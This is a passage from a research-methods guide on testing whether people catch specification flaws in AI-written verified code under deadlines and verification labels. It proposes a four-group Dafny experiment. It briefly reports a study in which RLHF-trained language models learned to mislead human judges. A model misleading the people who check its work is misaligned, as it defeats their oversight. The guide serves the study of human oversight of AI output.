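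Kuutila and colleagues compared papers on time pressure that used company data or experiments. Nine papers had evidence that quality falls under time pressure, and three reported that it rises, two of them with p-values above 0.9. Seven found that people worked more efficiently under time pressure, two found this only under moderate pressure, and two found that people worked less efficiently. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls because people have or use less time.

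Some tasks are hard to speed up. In an experiment on writing database queries, people with less time wrote fewer correct queries but did not work faster. Working out how the clauses of a specification combine may be similarly hard to speed up. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes an auditing experiment in which time pressure did more harm on the more complex of two tasks.

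Time pressure also seems to change what people look at. In an eye-tracking experiment that the 2019 review describes, people choosing software under a time limit focused on higher-level topics and spent less effort on details. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), a series of experiments with software testers, found that time pressure increased confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Both effects would make it harder to find flaws in a specification. A reviewer who neglects details may miss a flaw in a single index, and one who tries only correct outputs won't discover that the postcondition also accepts wrong ones.

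### Time limits on judging AI-written work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. People's error rates on programs from two versions of a model were 31.3% and 45.7%. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used people's accuracy under a time limit to measure how easy it was to check a model's solutions to school maths problems. Everyone in these experiments worked under a time limit, so the results don't show how much the limit affected accuracy.

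More recent experiments vary the time available, but for other tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people made pathology judgements with advice from an AI system. Their average reliance score rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Relying more on advice is harmful only when the advice is wrong, so the score doesn't show whether their judgements got worse. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also bases its recommendations about time pressure on a pathology study, and notes that the setting is not software review.

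The design of *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) would suit specifications better. Participants had either enough time or too little, and within each group some could use a language model early in the task, some late, some throughout and some not at all. Those with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of source material. But even with enough time, people who had the model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it. People can therefore rely on a tool even when they aren't in a hurry.

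*Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that people rely more on AI when they have less time. It compares 20 people who have one hour to build a web application with 20 who have four, and expects any valid measure of reliance on AI to be higher in the one-hour group. An experiment on reviewers would have to test that assumption.

### Why response times are no substitute for a deadline

Researchers usually record how long each verdict takes, so they could compare fast and slow verdicts without imposing a limit. But if slow verdicts catch more flaws, the comparison can't show whether the extra time helped people find them, because people may also take longer to confirm a flaw they have already found. For example, Kaufman and Murali's averages of 123 seconds for a caught flaw and 97 for a missed one could arise if everybody read for 97 seconds, half of them saw the flaw, and those who saw it spent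 another 26 seconds working out a counterexample. In that case, giving everybody 26 more seconds would not help anyone find the flaw.

In this example, a 100-second deadline would still lower the measured detection rate if reviewers had to finish the counterexample in that time. Researchers can avoid this by stopping the clock when a reviewer gives a verdict, locking the verdict, and then giving every reviewer the same short period to explain it.

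Slow and fast readers may also differ in skill or care. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite research in which people who reviewed fewer than 200 lines of code an hour found 56 to 66% of the defects, and people who reviewed more than 800 found 29 to 33%. Some of the slow readers may have been more careful and would have done better at any speed. The same may be true of the requirements review, in which students who took longer also found more defects (a correlation of 0.43).

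*Raising the Stakes* (2025) shows that slowing people down does not necessarily protect them from an AI system's wrong advice. People who took longer over a decision were less likely to follow the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. But people in the group with higher stakes took longer and, if anything, followed wrong advice more often, though the difference was not significant.

Researchers also cannot simulate a two-hour deadline by counting what unhurried readers have found after two hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen object that people with a real deadline work differently. Researchers could test this by telling one group it has ten minutes and another it has twenty, then stopping both after ten. Both groups would have the same time, so any difference in their results would come from the deadline they expected. Each person can be surprised only once, so the experiment would need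 many participants.

### Choosing the limits

Researchers can choose a time limit by first running a pilot without one. Suppose ten people take 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13 minutes to review a sorting specification. A six-minute limit would have stopped four of them, and a four-minute limit would have stopped seven. If researchers set each specification's limit from its own pilot times, for example at two-thirds of the median, long specifications won't cause more pressure than short ones.

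Reviewers without a time limit may take longer than they need, so more of them may be able to finish in four minutes than the pilot suggests. A second pilot with the limit in place can show whether they do, and whether hurried reviewers still do better than guessing. If their d′ is already close to 0, a misleading label can hardly lower it.

The comparison group should get a generous limit and see the same on-screen clock, so that the groups differ only in how much time they have. According to Mäntylä and Itkonen, some people in the database experiment could not finish even with the longest limit, so every condition involved time pressure. Testing three limits is better than testing two, because a little pressure may improve performance and a lot may reduce it. With only two limits, one on each side of the best amount of pressure, researchers could see no difference and wrongly conclude that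 time doesn't matter.

Giving everyone the same time limit puts more pressure on slow readers. Researchers could instead base each person's limit on their speed on practice items, without telling participants that practice speed sets the limit, since people who knew might slow down. This makes the pressure more equal but gives slow readers more time. If the aim is to study what happens when a team allows five minutes per specification, everyone should get five minutes.

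### Handling unfinished items

With a single deadline for the whole session, reviewers can choose which items to skip, and they will probably skip the hard ones. Leaving the skipped items out of the analysis makes hurried reviewers look better at catching flaws than they are.

Counting skipped items as accepted causes a different problem, because it makes skipping look like poorer judgment. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and no bias reads seven of every ten items and accepts the other three unread. The detection rate falls from 84% to 59% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 11%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 0.5, although the reviewer's d′ is still 2 and c is still 0 for the items they read.

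Giving each item its own time limit and showing the items in random order prevents reviewers from choosing which items to skip. When the time is up, the software can hide the item and require an immediate verdict on the six-point scale. Researchers should record which verdicts came after the limit and report the results with and without them. If a team would release a specification that nobody had finished reviewing, a flawed item the reviewer didn't finish counts as missed, whatever the reviewer would have guessed.

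An "undecided" option would be more realistic, but people may use it differently when they have a tool. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that even wrong advice had this effect. If a verification label also made people less willing to answer "undecided", excluding those answers would remove more hard items from the group without the label. It is safer to require a verdict and then ask whether the reviewer would have wanted more time.

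### Separating hurry from trust in the tool

Hurried reviewers may miss a flaw because they have too little time to find it or because they rely on the tool (automation bias). To separate these explanations, researchers can test reviewers under two time limits, each with and without a verification label.

Experimenters should compare d′ and c across the four conditions, since detection rates alone can mislead. Suppose the deadline lowers d′ from 2 to 1, and the label raises c from 0 to 0.5 with or without the deadline. Without the deadline, the label lowers the detection rate from 84% to 69%, a loss of 15 points. Under the deadline, it lowers the rate from 69% to 50%, a loss of 19 points. The label shifts reviewers' bias by the same amount in both cases, even though the larger loss makes hurried reviewers seem to rely on it more. They rely on it more only if the label raises c, or lowers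 d′, by more under the deadline than without it. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the label alone.

If the tool comments on the specification, it also matters whether reviewers see those comments before or after making their own decision. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), earlier experiments suggest that people under time pressure tend to stick with whichever came first, the AI system's recommendation or their own decision. Tufano and colleagues advise reading the code before the automated review, but this may work less well under a deadline, because a reviewer who has already accepted the code may ignore a correct warning.

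Researchers can plant some flaws that the tool reports and others that it misses, then give both kinds to two groups of hurried reviewers, one with the tool and one without. If the group with the tool misses more of the unreported flaws, its reviewers are relying on the tool to find them. If both groups miss equally many, lack of time is enough to explain the misses.

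## Participants, expectations and the choice of flaws

An experiment can separate the effects of time pressure from those of trust in the tool and still produce a detection rate that no team would see at work, because participants know they are in a study, many of the items are flawed, and the specifications are usually short. The comparison between groups is still fair if these conditions are the same for every group, but the conditions limit *external validity*, or how well a result carries over to other people, materials and settings.

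### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review a 160-line Java program that registers users of a web service. The program had two security flaws. It wrote users' personal data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm with well-known weaknesses. One of the four groups received no special instructions. The other three had to focus on security, and two of those also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions relevant to the program.

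| Instructions | People | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its counts (28 of 41) give 68%.

The instruction to focus on security tripled the probability of finding at least one flaw, from 24% (8 of 33 people) to 72% (84 of 117). That is a very large effect for a short instruction. According to the abstract, detection became eight times as probable, but it was the odds that increased eightfold. Several people without the instruction explained afterwards that they had been concentrating on other things, such as the structure and readability of the code. Everyone reviewed the same flawed program, so there is no false-alarm rate,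 and some of the gain could come from people reporting more problems in general. But general suspicion rarely leads someone to name the exact flaw, so most of the gain probably came from people looking in the right place.

Reviewers of verified code could be just as sensitive to instructions. Someone asked to "review this file" may spend the time on the program and overlook the specification. An experiment that instead asks whether the specification allows a wrong output will probably overstate how many flaws a team catches when told only to review the file. It could also hide the harm a verification label does if the label draws attention away from the specification, because the question may draw it back. Researchers should use the wording that real reviewers get or, if practice varies, give each wording to half the participants.

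The checklists brought no significant further gain, but this is weak evidence that they don't work. For the tailored checklist, the 95% confidence interval implied by the paper's standard error ranges from more than halving the odds of detecting the MD5 flaw to roughly quadrupling them. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, or not at all. The checklist also couldn't supply missing knowledge, and one participant who had the checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes from other experiments that checklists help in complex reviews but may reduce performance in simple ones.

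A checklist for specifications can reveal the flaw that reviewers are meant to find. "Must the output contain the same elements as the input?" is a sensible question about any sorting specification, but it also points reviewers to a missing permutation clause. Researchers who want to test a checklist should write it before they choose the flaws, and include some flaws that it doesn't cover.

Seeing one flaw might also lead reviewers to look for more of the same kind. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment that tested this by showing reviewers a comment that pointed out a bug. The comment did not make them look for similar bugs at the expense of others. This is mildly reassuring, although a flaw that reviewers find themselves may influence them more than someone else's comment.

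### When flaws are rare

Experimenters often make half the items flawed, for practical reasons. If only 5% of specifications were flawed, a reviewer would have to read 400 of them to encounter 20 flaws, which at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, planted bugs more densely than they occur in real code because fewer bugs would have required many more participants and made differences in reading speed distort the results more.

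People often miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

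Later experiments mostly agree. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much readier to answer that no target was present (c was about 1.8 standard deviations higher), but d′ did not change reliably. The true shift in c is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

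The effect also seems to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases reported as abnormal | d′ | c |
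| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and are rough, because they treat all the radiologists in each setting as one reader. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The lower d′ at work may therefore come from interruptions or tiredness rather than from the rarity of cancer.

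Each kind of flaw is rarer than flaws in general, which could make the problem worse. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare targets were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how hard they were to recognise.

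Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote among seven students missed more. A majority vote helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

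Only 10% of programmers rejected the flawed assertion for `common`. If three such programmers judged it independently, a majority would reject it about 3% of the time. Rejecting an assertion whenever *any* of the three objects would raise detection to 27%, but also raise the false-alarm rate from 8% to 22%.

### Does the effect apply to slow reading?

Fleck and Mitroff doubt that rarity matters much when people can take their time. They had 20 people look for a tool among pictures of other objects, a task that took less than three seconds per picture. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

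| Pictures with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the differences between the three rates were no longer significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but pressed the usual key too quickly. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a specification is unlikely to make that mistake. But with only ten people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real rise from 4 to 10%. The radiologists also missed more cancers at work, even though Fleck and Mitroff themselves say that reading an X-ray typically takes 30 to 90 seconds.

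Other explanations of the effect would apply to slow reading too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, which are at least as likely when reading a long specification as when searching a picture. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people who read news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. Judging a headline is more like judging a specification than finding an object in a picture is, but it takes far less reasoning.

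Tests with AI output provide only partial evidence. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the judgements concerned planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. That gives a c of about 0.7, a strong tendency to accept, but the share of errors never varied, so its effect is unknown. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varies the error rate in AI-written financial briefs, but the reviewer is another AI model. It checked more figures when told that errors were more common. The paper cautions that this is not direct evidence about people.

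The shift in bias probably carries over to specifications, because a reviewer who expects no flaw has little reason to reject something that looks fine. The rarity of flaws might also reduce sensitivity more than rarity does in visual search, since such a reviewer may stop reading early. If d′ grows with the square root of the number of checks, a reviewer who does half as many checks keeps about 71% of their d′.

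Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in c was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. Reviewers of specifications seldom find out so quickly, so the shift may be smaller at work than in many laboratory experiments. In some related classification tasks without feedback, people even started to count more borderline cases as the rare type.

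Practice rounds matter for the same reason. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled, and in either 20% or 50% of the images that came with feedback. People in the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells. So training reviewers on practice items that are half flawed may make them more suspicious than reviewers at work. The type of practice flaw can matter too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that inserting known targets with feedback mainly helped people find targets of the same kind.

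Telling participants that flaws are rare is, on its own, a poor substitute for making them rare. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment by Lau and Huang in which errors followed the actual share of targets, regardless of what participants had been told. The participants may not have believed the instructions, and other research found that both expectation and experience matter.

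A better test would give two groups 20 specifications each, with ten flawed in one group and two in the other. The researchers would rotate which two flawed specifications people in the second group see, and compare detection only on flawed specifications that both groups saw. This needs many participants, because each person in the second group reviews only two flawed specifications. If that is too expensive, researchers can make half the specifications flawed and report d′ and c, but they should not present the detection rate as the rate a team would achieve.

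### Who takes part

Researchers can easily recruit a group of students with similar training. Professionals know what review is like at work. Specialists in formal methods can read difficult specifications, but there are few of them, and some may recognise well-known examples. Online panels provide many participants, but most can't read Lean. Experience was a weak predictor of accuracy in the experiments by Siu and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali, so professionals won't necessarily do better.

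Different groups can also react differently to the same condition. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, while novices were more willing to report one when fractures were rare. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.04), but it is a reason not to use students alone to predict how specialists will react to rare flaws.

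The people who finish an experiment may differ from those who start it. Of the 522 people who opened Braz and colleagues' experiment, 357 left before the end and the researchers excluded another 15. If people who find the task hard tend to leave, those who remain will catch more flaws than average. Uneven dropout can also bias the comparison between conditions, and may have done so in Huang and colleagues' bug-repair experiment. Researchers should therefore report how many people started and finished in each condition.

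Exclusion rules can raise the detection rate in the same way. Someone who leaves no comments may be careless, or may have read everything and found nothing. Braz and colleagues looked at people with unusually short or long reviews and removed those who had left no comments and ignored the follow-up questions. It is safer to write such rules before seeing the results and to base them on something other than whether the person caught a flaw.

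A screening test can check that participants understand the notation. For example, researchers can show the definition of `Ordered` and ask which of three lists satisfies it. If many people would fail, an experiment without the test would measure how well participants read Lean rather than how well they review. But if actual reviewers would fail too, excluding people who fail makes reviewers look better at catching flaws than they are in practice.

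Attention checks are meant to find participants who aren't reading. An obviously flawed specification is a poor check, because it adds to the share of flawed items and reminds everyone to look for flaws. A question about the description, such as whether the function should keep repeated numbers, avoids both problems. Researchers should still report the results with and without participants who fail the check, because people don't always pay attention at work either.

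### Pay and outside help

Braz and colleagues donated five dollars to charity for each valid participant, regardless of what the participant found. Paying for right answers gives people more reason to try, but it also affects how readily they reject. If every right answer earns the same amount and flaws are rare, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it earns most of the available money and scores well on accuracy.

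Researchers can set the payments to reflect how serious each mistake is. Suppose a participant loses four points for a missed flaw and one for a false alarm. If the chance that an item is flawed is p, accepting it loses 4p points on average and rejecting it loses 1 − p, so a participant should reject whenever p is above 20%. A real team may have no such rule, and a bonus may make participants more careful than the team's reviewers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that giving targets different rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect.

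Participants working online can also get help without saying so. One of Braz and colleagues' participants searched the web for how strong MD5 is, and the researchers accepted such searches as part of normal work. Using an AI assistant is harder to accept because it can give participants the verdict. If participants paste specifications into one, the experiment measures the assistant as well as the person. If they do so more in one condition, for example when a deadline is short, that also distorts the comparison between conditions. Writing new specifications does not solve this, because current models can review items they have never seen.

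To measure what people can do unaided, researchers need supervised sessions or computers without access to an AI assistant. To learn what happens in a team whose reviewers normally use AI, they can give everyone the same assistant and record what people ask it. In unsupervised sessions, they can at least ask afterwards about outside help and promise that the answer won't affect payment, though some people who had help will still deny it.

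### Planted flaws and natural ones

An experimenter who plants a flaw knows where it is and can show other participants a sound version of the same specification. But experimenters can plant only the flaws they think of. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting something instead of inserting a mistake. A set with more deletions would probably have produced lower scores, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted mix compares with the errors in real papers.

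Natural flaws avoid that guesswork but introduce a selection problem. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) collects 187 bugs that reviewers on open-source projects had missed. These bugs are harder to spot than average because the sample leaves out everything the reviewers caught. Evans and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing cancers that radiologists had originally detected with some they had missed and could see only in retrospect. Researchers could likewise combine specification flaws that the first reader noticed with ones that only a later audit found.

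Flaws from language models are natural in another sense, but they go out of date. The assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment are useful for studying how people read, but a late-2026 system may no longer make the same mistakes. Newer systems may also test and repair their specifications before anyone sees them, as Feng and colleagues' system does. The remaining flaws will then mostly be ones the tests miss, and people may also find these harder to catch.

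The most relevant flaws are the ones that automated checks can't find, but experimenters can't put them in the answer key without another way to find them. Long manual audits and attempts to prove further properties will reveal some. Researchers can supplement these with planted flaws, provided they first run the current automated checks and discard the flaws that those checks catch.

It makes sense to use both a fixed set of planted flaws, which allows comparisons from year to year, and a new set from current systems, which shows what reviewers face now. For the new set, researchers should record the model, the date and the prompt, and use several systems so that the result doesn't depend on just one. They should also analyse the two sets separately, because an average would be misleading if a verification label lowered detection in only one of them.

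### Small items and large developments

Most experimental items fit on a few screens, but a verified program may depend on definitions in dozens of files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when a change involved more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. They were also more likely to catch defects in files with more complex code, perhaps because they took extra care, so size isn't the whole explanation. These findings are correlations, and changes spread over many directories may differ in other ways.

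The position of a flaw can also matter. In *First Come First Served*, 106 people reviewed code with two defects in different files, and the order of the files affected the detection rate of only one defect. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* notes that working memory affects how well people detect defects spread over several places. A detection rate measured on one-page specifications therefore probably overestimates the rate for a large Lean project.

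Researchers can test this without building a large project for every item. They could put the same bad definition of "permutation" directly above the theorem for some reviewers and in an imported file for others. The difference in detection rates would show how much harder the flaw is to catch when reviewers have to find the definition. A few specialists could then review one or two complete developments over several hours. That would be too few people to estimate a detection rate precisely, but enough for researchers to notice if these reviewers spent most of their time on problems that never arise in the short items.

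### Withholding the purpose

Because instructions have such a large effect, researchers often can't tell participants everything at the start. Braz and colleagues truthfully said that they wanted to improve code review, but did not mention security to the group without instructions. They asked for consent before the review. Afterwards they showed each participant where the two vulnerabilities were, explained their effects and asked whether the participant had found them. This *debriefing* also helped them interpret the results, because participants could explain why they had missed something.

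A false provenance label tells participants something untrue, so researchers should use one only if a truthful design can't answer the question, and should have an ethics board review the plan. The consent form can say that some details will be withheld until the end. In the debriefing, researchers should say which labels were false and why they used them, and let people withdraw their data. If others are still due to take part, researchers can ask those who have finished not to discuss the study's purpose, or wait until the last session is over to send the full explanation.

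Inserting flaws into real work is the most realistic option and the riskiest. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms, after getting approval from the hospital's ethics board and written consent from the radiologists, who didn't know which cases were tests. The researchers gave the test mammograms fictitious names and kept the readings out of official records. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on one learned that it was a test.

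A software team could follow the same procedure if its reviewers agree in advance. However, the dangerous outcome here is an approval, so the system would have to block the release of any inserted specification that a reviewer accepts. Only the researchers should see individual scores. Reviewers who think their manager will see the results may reject anything doubtful, and they can't freely refuse to take part if refusing could count against them.

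## A worked design

Existing experiments on labels and deadlines leave open whether either makes reviewers miss specification flaws in verified code. The design below is a new proposal that nobody has run. It would test whether reviewers of AI-generated verified code detect fewer flaws when they are told that the proof checker has accepted an item, and whether they detect fewer under a deadline.

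The closest existing experiment, by Kaufman and Murali, had neither a verification label nor a deadline. This design keeps their ten items per person, because their pilot participants began to lose attention after ten. The experiment needs 120 people, so the items are in Dafny, whose preconditions (marked `requires`) and postconditions (marked `ensures`) most programmers can quickly learn to read.

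### Four groups

Researchers randomly assign 120 people to four groups of 30. Two groups see a one-line label above each item: "Dafny has proved that this program meets its specification." The other two see the date of the last change in the same place. Within each pair, one group has more time than the other. Every item has passed Dafny's verifier, so the label is always true.

The short time limit for an item is two-thirds of the median time that pilot participants took on it, and the long limit is three times that median. All participants see the same clock. Each participant stays in one group throughout to avoid carry-over between conditions.

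Ter Beek and Ferrari call the conditions that researchers set *independent variables* and the outcomes they measure *dependent variables*. Anything else that could affect the outcome is a *controlled variable*. In this design, the controlled variables include the items, their order, the instructions and the pay. Researchers must keep these the same in all four groups or vary them at random.

### Collecting flaws from current models

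The flawed items should come from AI systems in current use. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable way to find them. The researchers' system had Claude Opus 4.7 write a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny, then translated the program into Rust. The researchers then ran tests that the model had not seen. Of the samples that passed the verifier, 11.5% failed the tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another.

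If a verified program gives a wrong output for a valid input, usually the postcondition accepts that output or the precondition excludes that input. The failed test then also serves as a case that exposes the flaw. But Vempaty and colleagues warn that a failed test doesn't always mean the specification is faulty, so someone has to check each case against the specification itself.

Some natural flaws are too obvious to use. When the same paper reproduced an older method, 94.7% of the verified samples on one benchmark had no postcondition. Such items would mostly test whether participants remember that a postcondition should be there.

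Collecting subtler flaws may take a lot of work. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write Lean specifications for the 161 problems of the CLEVER benchmark. By their count, Claude Opus 4.6 got 10 wrong in one run and 2 in another with better instructions. At those rates, finding 30 flaws would take between about 480 and 2,400 problems, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

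Using the benchmark's human-written specifications would be quicker, but might not show how well reviewers catch the model's mistakes. The audit found 80 of the 161 human-written specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. However, 48 of those 80 contain slips in Lean notation, whereas the model's mistakes were mostly missing constraints, and reviewers might be much better at catching one kind than the other.

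### Making the twins

Researchers repair each flawed specification with the smallest change that makes it sound. This gives a pair of twins, such as these specifications for finding the largest number in a non-empty list, adapted from an example by Vempaty and colleagues:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, r: int) {
  && (forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i] <= r)
  && r in s
}

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
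  requires |s| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)
```

This is the sound twin. The flawed twin lacks the line `&& r in s`, so it accepts 9 as the largest number in [5, 3, 7].

The experiment uses only flaws that make a specification too weak, meaning that the postcondition accepts wrong outputs or the precondition excludes valid inputs. Proof checkers miss these flaws. Both twins can use the same program, because a correct program that meets the sound specification also meets the weaker one. Dafny can therefore verify it against both. If the model's program was wrong, researchers can take a correct one from another attempt at the same problem. They should hide the loop invariants in both twins, since an invariant about something missing from the postcondition would reveal the flaw.

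Preconditions that admit too many inputs are unsuitable as planted flaws. A program verified for the extra inputs still handles all the intended ones, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to reject it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 specifications from models they had trained and found ten errors, all of this kind. Some specifications, for example, left out a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer.

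Ambiguous descriptions cause similar disputes. For 13 of the CLEVER problems, Sosso and colleagues found that the reference specification was sound but another reading of the description was just as defensible. The two readings most often differed on inputs at the edge of what is allowed, such as an empty list. Researchers can look for such cases by having several people or models each write a specification from the same description. Where the specifications differ, they should clarify the description or drop the problem.

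Each sound twin needs checking both by people and by proof, because in Wang and colleagues' test problems, each method caught specification errors that the other missed. Two experts can review each sound twin, and Dafny can check that it is equivalent to a specification someone else wrote from the same description.

To establish that equivalence, CLEVER requires a proof that a program meets one specification if and only if it meets the other. Sosso and colleagues point out that this holds trivially for any two specifications that no program can meet. A safer theorem is that every input-output pair satisfies either both specifications or neither.

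The experiment uses 30 pairs, split into six sets of five, and six versions of the test. Version 1 has the flawed twins from set 1 and the sound twins from set 2, version 2 has the flawed twins from set 2 and the sound twins from set 3, and so on, until version 6, which has the flawed twins from set 6 and the sound twins from set 1. Five people in each group take each version, so 20 people judge each twin, and nobody sees both twins of a pair.

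### A session

Participants start with a 20-minute tutorial on reading Dafny specifications. It explains what the verifier proves, so everyone understands the label, but doesn't warn that a specification can be wrong even when the proof is valid. Such a warning might remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

Participants then take a five-question test. Each question gives a short specification and three outputs, only one of which satisfies the specification. Participants need at least four right answers to continue, and somebody who guesses every time has a 4.5% chance of passing. The questions don't involve finding flaws, because the test should select people who can read Dafny, whether or not they are good reviewers.

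Each of the ten items has a description, a specification and a program. Participants must approve an item if its specification guarantees what the description requires, and reject it otherwise. This instruction draws attention to the specification and may hide some of the label's harm. A vaguer one would be worse, since participants could notice the flaw and still approve the item because the program works.

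After giving a verdict, participants state how likely they think it is to be right, from 50 to 100%. They know that about half the items are flawed. The software then locks the verdict and gives everyone two minutes to justify it. Those who rejected the item point to the faulty part or enter a case that exposes the flaw. Those who approved it enter a wrong output that the specification rejects. The software records the verdict and justification times separately.

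The twins make it easy to mark the cases. If a participant rejects the flawed `Max` specification and enters [5, 3, 7] with the output 9, the software checks that case against both twins. Only the flawed one accepts it, so the case exposes the flaw. If an answer only points to a faulty part, someone who doesn't know the participant's group marks it.

Sessions are supervised, and participants cannot use an AI assistant. After the last item, they answer questions about the label above the items, what an accepted proof guarantees, and how hurried they felt. These *manipulation checks* show whether participants noticed the label and whether the short time limit put them under pressure.

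### Exclusions and pilots

Kaufman and Murali kept 86 of their 106 submissions, dropping people who failed an attention check. They also dropped the 18 answers, out of 737, that took less than 20 seconds. That cutoff would be a mistake in this design, because people with a short time limit have a good reason to answer quickly. It would remove more answers from the hurried groups and could hide the effect of the deadline.

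Excluding people before assigning them to groups is safer than excluding them afterward. Only people who pass the reading test enter the experiment, and the main analysis includes all of them. Researchers can repeat the analysis without very fast answers to see whether the result changes. If someone leaves early, their completed items still count, and researchers report how many people left each group. If about as many people fail the reading test as Kaufman and Murali excluded, researchers will have to recruit about 150 people to end up with 120.

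The first pilot has no time limits. With 24 people, each pair gets eight readings, enough to estimate a rough median time. Both twins of a pair should have the same limit, because different limits would give participants a hint. The pilot may also reveal that a description is unclear or that a "sound" item has a flaw. Researchers should fix or replace those items, but keep items that are merely hard. A second pilot with the short limit can show whether hurried participants still do better than guessing.

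These pilots are far too small to estimate the effect of the label. With 12 people in each condition, luck alone could easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points.

### How many people

Suppose participants without the label reject 50% of the flawed items, close to what Kaufman and Murali found, and the label lowers this to 35%. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which here means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the label's true effect is that large. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

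If every judgement came from a different person, the number needed at each level (label shown or label hidden) would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two rates, and the last term is the squared difference between them. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of judgements.

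However, each participant judges five flawed items, and five judgements from one person are less informative than five from different people. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's results are. At 0, whether someone caught one flaw doesn't help predict whether they will catch the next. At 1, each person catches either all the flaws or none, so four of their five judgements are redundant. At 0.2, a fifth of the variation is between people. With an average detection rate of 50%, individual rates would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

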